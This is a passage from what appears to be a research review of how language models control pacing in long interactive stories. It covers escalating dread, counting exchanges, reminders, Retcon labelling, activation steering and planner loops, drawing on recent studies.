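The even and rushed stories have the same net drift, and the even story has the same average as its reverse. Using both measures separates all three, but many other paths also have an average of 5 and a drift of +8, including one that stays at 1 for half the story and then jumps to 9. A test of pacing still needs to measure how far the story is from the whole requested path.

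It is unclear how much of this applies to pace. The assistants are small and old by current standards, and emphasis on values is different from the rate of events. The probe was trained on standalone texts, and its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the labels. Nobody checked it against human judgements of these conversations. One model played every user. The design still seems worth copying, with users and assistants pushing in both directions and the researchers scoring every reply.

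### Are slow courses harder to obtain than fast ones?

"Slow" covers several properties of a story, and the evidence differs from one to another. The studies of stories therefore don't establish that models rush in general, or that slow stories are harder to get.

Delaying an event probably goes against the models' default. GPT-4 placed its climaxes early, and newer models gave away their endings well before the last page, so a user who wants the ghost hidden until exchange 30 may have to work against that tendency. GPT-4's plots also had low arousal, and the debates grew more pleasant, which suggests that keeping dread high could be harder than keeping it low. A steady climb from 1 to 9 might then fail late in the story, when it should be most frightening. There is almost no evidence on the number of events per exchange, though the repetitive debates hint that models left alone can stall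 as well as rush.

None of these studies compared a request for a slow course with a request for a fast one. A fair comparison would have to measure each model's default rate first, then request rates equally far from it. Suppose dread rises by 0.25 points per exchange when nobody asks for a rate. If a researcher requests 0.10 and 0.30, the faster request will probably look easier to satisfy, but only because it is closer to the default.

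| Requested slope | Change requested | Delivered slope (invented) | Share of the change delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.19 | 30% |
| 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.37 | 60% |

Here the model really is harder to slow down than to speed up. The researcher should again take the slopes from the early exchanges, and should repeat the test with several models and kinds of story. Timed events need a separate test, with some requests for the ghost to appear earlier than it otherwise would and others for it to appear later.

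The simulated player should vary too. It should be patient in some conversations, impatient in others, and have no instructions about speed in the rest. Otherwise, a model that rushes only because the player is impatient would look like one that rushes by default.

If models deliver about half of any requested change, in either direction, users can compensate by exaggerating their requests. If models fall short only on requests for a slower pace, exaggeration may not be enough, because users might again have to ask for a story that grows calmer.

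## Scene length and timed events: whether models keep count

Instructions such as "scenes of about eight exchanges" and "no ghost before exchange 30" require the model to count exchanges. At every reply, it has to recall the rule, work out which exchange it is writing, compare that with the number in the rule, and then act or hold back. If the ghost appears at exchange 22, any of these steps may have failed.

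Most of the evidence on these steps comes from short prompts, long texts and agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Applying it to scenes in a conversation is an inference. Researchers have tested turn limits and delayed instructions directly, but no one seems to have measured whether scenes last as long as a user asks.

### Recalling the rule at the right moment

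Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an intention later, at the right time. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out that remembering an intention doesn't guarantee good timing. For example, an agent may recall a request to share some slides during a discussion of revisions, when it is still too early to share them.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model remembers a fact and whether it acts on that fact unprompted. In a typical case, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk, talks about other things, and later says "I've arrived." The model should then mention the cello. When asked directly about such facts, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it acted on them unprompted in under 40% of cases in the longest conversations,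 down from over 90% in the shortest.

Explicitly banning the ghost until exchange 30 should help. On tasks involving times and deadlines, explicitly asking for a reminder raised GPT-4.1's success from 59% to 81%, and from 26% to 58% when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long. When the triggering message also contained another request, success with an explicit reminder was only 51%, and 33% in the 40,000-token conversations. This is usually the case in a story, because every message from the heir calls for a response to what she has just done.

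Newer models give needed reminders much more reliably, but they can also give needless ones. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the needed reminders, or 92% when the message contained another request. It also gave a needless reminder in 56% of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem.

### Counting the exchanges

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, with Claude Fable 5 at 317. Accuracy collapsed beyond each model's limit. Reasoning did not change the median, though it used about 224 times as many tokens.

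A story of 40 exchanges is just within the median capacity. But exchanges should be easier to count than identical letters, because a model can use their content to find its place again. It can note that exchange 9 is where the heir left the library, but if it notes "20 so far" in a row of identical letters, it can't find that place again. In the same study, three models handled other long tasks at up to several times their counting capacity when they could write down a running value and find it again. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) likewise reports that step-by-step reasoning improves the counting of separate records in a long text.

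Short counts are easy for all but the smallest models. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items perfectly, and the 2-billion version was right 78% of the time. Tracking scene length may be harder, because a model has to find the latest scene change before it can count from there, and the paper's main finding is that models struggle to locate the last few items in a list.

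A model that can count may still not do so unless something prompts it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) took eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps with delayed tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00. The models could see the time of day only by checking a clock. Without any aids, they made 106 checks in 640 steps in total, including checks of email and other sources. Similarly, a model has to work out the number of the current exchange from the transcript.

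### Comparing the numbers

Once a model has the number, comparing it with a threshold is probably the easiest step. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 100% across six languages.

The researchers also looked for where in the models the comparison happens. They copied the internal state at one layer from a donor prompt into another prompt and checked whether the answer changed. One donor prompt made the condition false. Another kept the condition true but swapped the two answers, so that the answer for "greater than 5" became "cat". In a band of middle layers, the first donor nearly always changed the answer and the second almost never did. Those layers therefore encode whether the condition holds,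 and later layers encode the word to output.

The model tests a condition and acts on it at different stages, at least for this rule. The researchers found no general mechanism for acting on the condition. A direction in the model's internal states that switched "dog" and "cat" had no effect on an unrelated pair of words. Keeping a ghost out of a scene is very different from choosing between two words, so good performance at the comparison is weak evidence that a model will hold the ghost back.

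### Acting and holding back

Banning an event may be easier than requiring one at a set time. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions together with a problem to solve. Adding the problem lowered compliance by 2% to 21%. Compliance hardly fell for instructions to avoid something, and fell most for instructions to do something at the end of the reply. The study tested single replies, but if the pattern extends to conversations, models should follow "no ghost yet" more reliably than "end the scene now".

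However, a ban has to hold at every exchange. If a model has a 1% chance of letting the ghost appear at each of the first 29 exchanges, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%.

Prompting a model to check more often can make it act too often. Liu and Gabriel score each setup with

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of correct actions, f the number of false alarms and m the number of misses. When the models could choose whether to receive periodic nudges to check the clock and other sources, the average score over the eight models was 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. Forcing a nudge every 30 simulated minutes lowered the average to 57.8%. False alarms rose to 489, compared with 199 without any nudges.

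*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest tests in conversation, in which two copies of a model played cooperative games with a limit of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. The models sometimes reached the final turn without giving an answer, and reminders on the last two turns fixed this. They also stopped too soon. On one image task, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than 4 of its 16 allowed turns on average, although the instructions urged the players not to finish until they were sure.

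### Requested numbers of sections and turns

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for stories, code and other texts with 5 to 500 sections, all in one reply. The models failed in about half of the tasks with up to 50 sections and in every task with more. When asked for 100 sections, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21, GPT-4o mini 7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2. The models wrote between 1% and 32% of the requested number of words. Some stopped early, and others jumped from an early section straight to the last one.

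The researchers also attached requirements to particular sections, such as a keyword or a theme, which is similar to asking for the ghost to appear in a particular exchange. Most models met these requirements fairly well in texts of 5 to 50 sections. In texts of 500 sections with 100 such requirements, no model met more than 40.

These limits are probably out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. They also reflect both miscounting and an inability to write a very long reply. That inability matters less in conversation, because the user's next message keeps the story going. Jumping to the last section is more relevant, since a model could skip from the first scene to the confrontation in the same way.

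Models have similar trouble with dialogues of a requested length. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), models asked to write a whole counselling dialogue of a given length, such as 60 to 80 turns, often ended it too soon or let it run far too long. Setting out the dialogue's structure in the prompt helped substantially. When two models played the parts instead, the conversation often ran until the software cut it off at the maximum number of turns. A scene might run on in the same way if neither the user nor the model ends it.

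### Estimating how much is left

To end a scene after eight exchanges, a model should also have a rough idea of how many exchanges its remaining events will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecast on agents that solved puzzles, searched for information, fixed software or managed a warehouse. The researchers let each agent finish, then replayed its record up to each turn, told it how much it had spent by then and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. Depending on the model and task, the range contained the true amount between 0% and 50% of the time.

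In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. After using 60% of their budget in runs that later failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time. Task performance was only weakly related to forecasting accuracy.

A storyteller with the same bias would underestimate how many exchanges the remaining events need. It would then start closing the scene too late, so the scene would overrun or end in a hurry. GPT-4's film plots show the opposite tendency, with early climaxes, and nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in a conversation.

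### Showing the remaining budget after every turn

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents had to complete everyday tasks by writing code that operated simulated apps. With a limit of 36 steps, untrained Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 4 billion parameters succeeded within the budget only 37% and 19% of the time, respectively. Some of these failures reflect task difficulty. Because every agent saw the budget, the study shows that a counter isn't enough by itself but doesn't measure how much it helps.

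Training made the agents use the number. Let R be 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, C the amount spent and B the budget. One of the simplest rewards was

R if C ≤ B, and 0 if C > B

This reward came within 3.3 percentage points, on average, of the best method at each budget. Agents trained with it and similar rewards made more calls to the apps per step when the budget was tight, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent that saw the same budget but was rewarded only for completing the task made about one call per step at any budget. The improvement carried over to budgets that hadn't appeared in training.

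But a budget is only an upper limit. A model trained with this reward could end every scene meant to last eight exchanges after two without losing any reward, so a reward for scene length would also have to penalise scenes that end too early.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) isolates the effect of a countdown. Two copies of GPT-5.1 had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and the software deducted time for each message according to its length. The models reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message came with the number of seconds left. Repeating the original limit at every turn didn't consistently have the same effect.

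The countdown helped a lot, but two-thirds of the negotiations still failed. When the limit was five to nine turns rather than a length of time, 98% to 100% ended in a deal. The timed negotiations had also lasted about seven messages, so the models could reach agreement in that many. Turns therefore seem much easier for models to handle than seconds, at least in short conversations. This is encouraging for scenes of eight exchanges, but it is weaker evidence that a model can make a ghost wait for 30 exchanges.

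### The ghost story with a visible counter

Suppose the software adds "exchange 17 of 40" to the user's message. The counter changes only one of the four steps.

| Step at exchange 17 | Without a counter | With "exchange 17 of 40" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the rule | Find "not before exchange 30" in the first message | The same |
| Count | Count 17 user messages | Read the number |
| Compare | 17 is less than 30 | The same |
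| Act or hold back | Keep the ghost out of a frightening scene | The same |

If the software has dropped or summarised the early messages, the counter also supplies a number that the model could no longer work out.

For the ghost, an accurate count matters mainly near exchange 30. A model that overcounts by two may introduce the ghost at exchange 28, but the same error makes no difference at exchange 12 because the ban still applies. If the ghost does appear at exchange 12, the model has more likely failed to recall the rule or to follow it than miscounted, and a counter wouldn't prevent either failure.

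Scene changes are due at exchanges 9, 17, 25 and 33, and a small miscount can mistime any of the four. The overall counter helps only if the earlier scenes ended on time. Suppose the second scene began at exchange 10 instead of 9. Exchange 17 is then its eighth, so the next scene should begin at exchange 18. A model that followed the original schedule would change the scene at 17, one exchange too early. A second counter, such as "exchange 8 of 8 in this scene", would avoid this, but something has to detect each scene change and restart the count.

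Ordinary software can keep the overall count by adding one for each user message. Asking the model to keep its own records is riskier, at least with a small model. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had to list, before each reply, which of the user's rules were in force. Its record was correct 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less often than when it kept no record. A current model could probably keep track of a single number, but there is little reason to use it for that.

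He and colleagues also kept the count outside the model when they tried to fix the missing sections. Their program tracks the current section and, once it reaches its target length, waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph, then makes the next section's title much more likely. It also blocks the model from stopping before the last section. With this method, a small model averaged 78% of the requested length on the 100-section task, compared with 32% for the best unaided model.

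Software can also do the comparison, as NARRA-Gym's thresholds do, and send the model an instruction when the count reaches the set number. The reminders that fixed the missed final turns worked this way. In the negotiations, a message that time was running out sometimes worked better than the number of seconds left. At exchange 8 of a scene, "end the scene in this reply" may therefore work better than "exchange 8 of 8", because the model doesn't have to recall what the number means.

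## Steering from inside the conversation

A counter shows a model where it is in the story, but the model still has to write the right amount of dread for that point. Users and developers can try to control the amount by changing the instructions, the transcript or the model's internal activations. Researchers have mostly tested whether such changes keep a property of the text at one level, but the dread in the ghost story has to rise with every exchange.

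### What users already do

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who have relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They drew on about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. They use "steering strategies" to mean the explicit actions people take on a platform to create, maintain or recover a companion, such as writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another company's chatbot. They also cite earlier work in which people reworded their requests or overlooked replies that didn't fit the companion they had in mind.

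Participants found changes by the companies, such as model updates and new guardrails, more disruptive than public opinion or the views of people around them. Much of their steering was therefore meant to keep a companion the same. The study describes what people do and why, but doesn't test how well each strategy works.

A standing instruction suits that aim because it stays the same from exchange 5 to exchange 35, but this is a drawback for a story that should escalate. The user can write a schedule into the instruction, such as one more point of dread every five exchanges, but then the model has to keep count. Moving to another model changes how the story develops by default, but the old pace may carry over if the user brings the transcript along, just as several models in the simulated investment fund kept drifting after they took over another model's record. A direct request such as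 "calm this down" avoids both problems, but the user has to notice the pace and step out of the story to correct it.

### When to remind a model, and what to say

The September 2026 experiment in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* varied the timing and content of reminders. A model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day for 14 exchanges. After every two exchanges, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models. Half the students had strong symptoms and half had moderate ones.

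One kind of reminder was a two-sentence request to remember the persona, and another repeated the full description. The third was a correction of two to four sentences, written by a separate monitor model that compared each symptom's current rating with its first. Reminders came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

| Content | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
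|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when a reminder could first have an effect. During that period, the score with targeted corrections fell by about 1.6 points. It had already fallen by about six points before the first correction.

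Waiting for the model to drift before intervening had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. A trigger can act only after the model has drifted, and this one went off so often that the typical conversation got four or five general reminders instead of three. Content mattered more than timing. The full description did somewhat better than the short reminder, and the targeted correction did far better than either. Some of the targeted correction's lead may come from the scoring, because the monitor used ratings from the same judges who measured the result to decide what to correct.

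The general reminders seem to have worked only briefly. Each one was visible to the model for only one reply. The score fell by an average of 0.55 points between ratings when a short reminder came between them, compared with 4.77 points when there was none. The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the difference. In extra runs with five reminders instead of three, the total decline was only slightly smaller.

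The short reminder slowed the decline significantly for students with strong symptoms but not for those with moderate ones. The researchers didn't test whether the effect differed reliably between the two groups. If it did, and if dread behaves the same way, "remember the mood" may be enough to keep a story terrifying but not to keep it moderately frightening, at a 4.

The targeted correction would be the easiest of these to put on a schedule. The monitor already receives a target and a current value for each symptom, and the target was the value at the start. For the ghost story, software could instead set a new target at each exchange. At exchange 17 the target would be about 4.3, and if the last replies scored 6, the monitor's correction might be to have the heir find an ordinary cause for the footsteps.

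### Labelling the conversation so far

A prompting method called Retcon sets a level for each reply directly. Its name comes from serial fiction, where a "retcon" rewrites what happened in earlier instalments. Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retcon*, build the prompt in three steps:

1. A scoring program measures the property in each earlier message.
2. Software inserts an instruction before the message that asks for exactly the level the message turned out to have.
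3. A final instruction asks for the level wanted now.

In the ghost story, the model's context might include "write this at dread 2" before the reply set in the library, although nobody gave that instruction at the time. Every labelled reply then becomes an example of writing at a requested level. Ordinary prompting with examples provides only one example per sample conversation, at the end.

The property tested was the difficulty of the English, on the six-level scale language schools use, from A1 for beginners to C2. The researchers wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns each, used ten as examples, and cut the other ten off at every possible point. At each point they asked a Gemini model for a reply at each of the six levels. A separate model scored the replies.

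| Prompt | Mean squared error | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1.62 | 1.3 |
| Retcon, labelling only the current conversation | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| Retcon with sample conversations, best result | 0.54 | 0.7 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Retcon did best with four sample conversations and ordinary prompting with eight. Ordinary prompting still did worse when given 100 examples, so the number of examples can't fully explain the difference. Kogan and colleagues suggest that placing the examples close together and close to the final instruction also helps, but they haven't separated these effects. The same scoring model wrote the labels and measured the errors. Its mean squared error against a human expert was just under 0.4, so a person might find the replies further from the requested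 level than the measured errors indicate.

These results bear more directly on escalation than most, because the model had to move a stated amount away from the level of the preceding text. They also fit the formality experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where worked examples widened the range of control. But the earlier messages always came from the researchers, so errors couldn't build up as they can in a live story. The study also covers only one property and one older model.

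Labels might reduce the influence of a bad precedent. If the reply at exchange 12 jumped to dread 6 and is labeled 6, a request for 3.5 at exchange 13 clearly means something calmer. But a story that has risen steadily to 6 contains no example of a 7, whereas the test conversations deliberately mixed beginner and advanced English. Sample conversations that cover the whole scale would help. The method also needs a scorer that runs during the conversation, and Kogan and colleagues warn that measuring emotion could be hard.

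### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the numbers inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. In the version of the method that Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use, software changes the activation h at one layer to

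h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is a direction of length 1 that represents a concept, ‖h‖ is the size of the activation, and α is the strength of the push. With α = 0.3, the push is 30% as large as the activation. Steering this way requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do it unless the company offers it.

The simplest way to find a direction for dread is to average the activations for frightening texts and subtract the average for other texts. If most of the frightening texts happen to be about old houses, the result will push the model toward old houses as well as toward dread. Xenos and colleagues try to remove such side effects with

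v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

where μ_target is the average for the concept, μ_all is the average over many concepts, and P is a filter. The filter keeps the directions in which texts about the concept vary strongly and texts about other concepts vary little. In one test, the researchers took about 90% of the texts from a single topic. This lowered the steering score by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

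They then held 20-exchange conversations with Qwen3-8B about five concepts, such as islands or textures, with six different openings for each. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how fully it contained the concept and how fluent it was, and a score of 1 counted as a pass. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed in the first three exchanges and in the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
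|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered direction | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Linear-AcT, which reshapes activations in several layers | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Simple difference of averages | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE, which takes the main direction of variation | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |

The weaker methods failed. With the simple difference of averages, the model repeated text in loops. Two other methods stayed fluent only because they barely steered the model, and fewer than one in ten of their replies matched the target concept.

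The filtered direction's lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, is less secure than it looks. Each figure rests on 90 replies from 30 conversations, so the gap is about eight replies. The system prompt also kept every reply fluent, while about one in six steered replies failed on fluency. After the first exchange, the judge stopped checking replies for relevance, so a reply could pass even if it ignored what the user had just said, which would be a serious fault in a story. The results for single replies are more encouraging for conveying dread, because the method produced stronger expressions of emotion than prompting did on all three models tested.

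### A dial for any instruction

A separate direction for every concept is inconvenient. The method in *DIAL* (2026) takes any instruction in words, along with a number for how strongly to follow it. It starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one from the model without the instruction and one with it, and combines them:

π_α ∝ π_without^(1−α) × π_with^α

At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at α = 1 it has the same effect as in ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate its effect. Computing both sets for every token is slow, so the researchers trained an adapter, a small added network, that edits the activations to get nearly the same result in a single pass. They trained it on values of α from 0.5 to 2.

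The multi-turn test combined ten unrelated requests into one conversation, with α fixed at 2. When the user stated the concept only in the first message, prompting scored 1.44 out of 2 for the concept on the first reply, 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth. A model with no steering scored 0.16. The adapter, which acts on every token, scored 1.55, 1.13 and 0.69 on the same three replies. Prompting lost more than half its score after one exchange, which is too sudden for gradual drift. The model may have treated the instruction as applying only to the first request.

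Restating the concept in every message solved most of the problem. Prompting then scored 1.27 on the tenth reply, and prompting with the adapter scored 1.62.

The original adapter had learned only from single replies, and its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance to the request, fell to 0.75 by the tenth exchange. When the researchers trained a version with one to four unrelated turns before half the requests, its score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten exchanges. Prompting with the concept restated in every message scored 1.34 at the tenth exchange, so a user without access to the activations could have done nearly as well by repeating the request.

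### From a steady level to a rising one

Keeping a concept at a steady level may still require changing the steering strength during a conversation. At constant strength, the share of on-concept replies rose slightly with the filtered direction, while the original adapter's concept score fell by more than half. A conversation may also drift back toward the model's preferred values, as happened in tests by Liscio and colleagues. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than 20 exchanges may benefit from steering that weakens over time, but they didn't test this.

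The closest test of a changing level involves a single switch, in *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token and uses them through attention. The method computes keys and values from a short description, such as one of a warm and caring assistant, and adds them at selected layers without putting the words in the transcript. Software can swap the description at any time.

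In 204 dialogues of 8, 16 or 24 turns, the user asked partway through for a different style, for example anxious instead of dismissive. A judge subtracted the score for the old style from the score for the new one, so zero means both were equally present. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the swapped description scored 0.82, activation steering 0.53 and prompting 0.44. On Llama-3.1-8B, activation steering scored 1.55, the swapped description 1.52 and prompting 1.18. The comparison put prompting at a disadvantage because the original style instruction stayed in place after the switch. The swapped description produced the lowest-quality replies on both models.

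A single switch is enough for "faster now", but steady escalation needs many small steps of the right size. Asking for those steps in words may not work. *DIAL* told Gemma-2-9B to adopt a persona at level 1 out of 10, and judges scored the persona at 90.9 out of 100. At level 10, they scored it at 93.8. The adapter gave a much wider range, averaged over seven personas. Gemma-2-9B is small and old, so newer models may handle such numbers better.

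| Strength α | Persona score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 96 |
| 1 | 76 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 88 | 79 |
| 2 | 91 | 74 |

The persona score doesn't rise evenly with α. If a developer raised α in equal steps from 0.5 to 2 over 40 exchanges, and these single-reply scores carried over, half of the increase in the score would come by about exchange 10. The story would escalate too early, like the rushed ghost story but less severely. Choosing each α from the measured curve would fix this, but every property needs its own curve. At α = 0.5, the humorous persona already scored 78, while the apathetic one scored 3. The effect of a given α also changes as the conversation grows, so the software would probably have to score each reply and adjust α. Coherence is lowest at the top of the range, so the prose might break down at the story's climax.

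All of these methods could follow a schedule in principle.

| Method | What would change at each exchange | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | The level it names | One persona throughout |
| Targeted correction | The monitor's target | One target per conversation |
| Retcon | The level in the final instruction | Six levels, after transcripts written in advance |
| Activation steering | The strength α | One strength for 10 or 20 exchanges |
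| Swapped description | The description | One switch |

None of these tests asked for a level that rises step by step through a live conversation. Retcon seems the most promising method for this, since it has already produced different levels on request and works through an ordinary prompt. A first test could ask for dread to rise from 1 to 9 over 40 exchanges, include the labels in only half of the conversations, and measure how much each story differs from the requested levels. The schedule could be a fixed list of 40 numbers, so the test wouldn't need a separate module to choose each turn's target.

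Timed events depend more on what happens in a reply than on its mood. When the instruction was given only to the adapter, Gemma-2-9B satisfied 73% of rules about a whole reply, such as its format or length, compared with 81% for ordinary prompting. For rules that required a particular word in a particular place, the rates were 10.5% with the adapter and 89.5% with prompting. A developer might therefore use activation steering for the dread and a plain instruction at exchange 30 to bring in the ghost.

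## Planners that set the course turn by turn

Retcon, targeted corrections and activation steering can all aim for a different level of dread in each reply, but they need a planner to choose the level. The planner is usually ordinary software, a second language model or both. Before each reply, it sends the writing model a private instruction, so the writing model doesn't have to count exchanges or plan 40 of them ahead.

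### The loop

At the start, the planner turns the user's request into a stored target path. For the ghost story, this could be a list of 40 dread levels, a ban on the ghost through exchange 29 and the exchanges at which scenes should change. Before each reply, the planner then does three things:

1. It estimates the current state, for example by having a judge model score the dread in the latest reply.
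2. It compares that estimate with the path.
3. It gives the writing model an instruction for this turn only, and removes the previous one so that old targets don't pile up in the transcript.

A fixed schedule skips the first two of these steps. It sets the dread level for exchange 12 at 3.3, whatever has happened in the story. This takes less compute, and a judge's mistakes can't affect it. It may be enough if the model can reach a stated level from wherever the story is. It works less well if the schedule lists changes instead of levels, because an instruction like "raise the dread slightly" leaves every earlier error in place.

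### Three exchanges of the ghost story

In an invented example, the reply at exchange 11 scores 5 for dread, while the planned level is 3.1. An immediate drop to the planned level might feel abrupt, so this planner halves the excess at each exchange.

| Exchange | Dread in the last reply | Level on the path | What the heir does | Level requested | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Calls out to whatever is breathing | 4.2 | The noise is the old boiler. Add no new threat. |
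| 13 | 4.2 | 3.5 | Goes down to the cellar anyway | 3.9 | The cellar is empty except for a child's shoe. |
| 14 | 4.5 | 3.7 | Picks up the shoe | 4.2 | The shoe is her own, from a childhood visit. |

Each instruction also keeps the ghost out of sight. At exchange 13 the model writes the cellar too darkly and reaches 4.5 instead of 3.9, so the planner adjusts for the overshoot at exchange 14. The planner also reads the heir's message, so it can use the cellar instead of keeping her out. A fixed schedule would have set targets of 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7 and suggested nothing about the boiler or the shoe.

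The earlier equation for accumulating errors shows what such a loop could achieve. Suppose every reply overshoots by ε and the story keeps all of its excess dread. If the planner removes a share k of the excess each time, then

eₜ = (1 − k)eₜ₋₁ + ε

and the excess levels off at ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and k = 0.5, that is 0.2 points, compared with three points after 30 exchanges without a planner. If the writing model delivers only a third of each correction, the excess still levels off at 0.6, so the loop can tolerate a model that responds weakly.

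It is much less robust to a biased judge. If the judge scores dread b points too low, the excess settles at b + ε/k, so a one-point error leaves the story 1.2 points above the path. The model may also overreact. The small models in the GenCtrl formality tests often overshot when told how far they had missed. The swings will grow if a model's corrections are more than twice the size needed.

### Staged anger in simulated users

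The most direct evidence on escalation comes from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a fixed schedule to make simulated users put chatbots under gradually increasing emotional pressure. In pilot runs, where the simulated users had only a personality profile, some became hostile at once and others stayed emotionally flat. The study therefore added a pacing function, which divides the turn number t by the total number of turns T and picks one of five instructions based on the result. The last column applies this function to a conversation of 40 exchanges.

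| t/T | Instruction to the simulated user | Turns out of 6 | Exchanges out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Introduce a morally complex situation with mild detachment or confusion | 1 | 1–7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Judge others and avoid responsibility | 2 | 8–15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Express blame, disdain or frustration | 3 | 16–23 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Challenge the assistant directly | 4 | 24–31 |
| 0.8 and above | Restate the position with finality, tired or disengaged | 5–6 | 32–40 |

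An emotion classifier then scored every user message in six-turn conversations. With the schedule, average anger and disgust rose sharply from the first turn and peaked around turns 3 and 4. Neutral language increased in turns 5 and 6. Without the schedule, the averages stayed nearly flat. The peak matches the turns where the instructions call for blame and confrontation, so the simulated users followed the schedule on average.

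This is good evidence that turn-by-turn instructions can shape an emotional course, but the test had limits. The flat average without a schedule may hide individual conversations that jumped to hostility, as some did in the pilots. The researchers tested only one course, so the result doesn't show calibration. The conversations were also only six turns long. Over 40 exchanges, the simulated user would get the same instruction about eight times in a row, and its anger might rise in steps or keep climbing within each phase.

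The schedule steered the user's side of the conversation, but it also affected the chatbots. Deng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with at least one failure, such as a stock reply to a user who was getting angrier, rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama-3-8B. A planner that steers only the chatbot therefore has to allow for escalation by the user.

### Directors that react to the conversation

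In *EmoPatient*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) built a reactive planner for simulated patients, with whom doctors can practise giving bad news. A language model called the Emotion Director reads the latest exchange and rates the patient from 1 to 5 on intensity (how strongly they express emotion) and stability (how composed and coherent they remain). It then sets both numbers for the next reply and adds a short note on tone. A patient at intensity 1 might calmly ask what happens next, while one at intensity 5 is terrified and can't cope.

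The researchers ran 15-turn conversations between a simulated physician and patients based on 20 profiles. They compared patients guided by the Director with patients given no emotional instructions and patients given a fixed prompt about plausible reactions. GPT-5-mini rated the strength of four emotional reactions in each conversation from 1 to 5. The table gives the results when GPT-4o mini played the patient.

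| Reaction | No emotional instructions | Fixed prompt | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| Fear | 3.43 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Breakdown | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Mixed feelings | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.62 |

Across four models and four reactions, the Director scored highest in 13 of 16 comparisons. The fixed prompt produced slightly more shock with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini's score for mixed feelings was highest with no emotional instructions.

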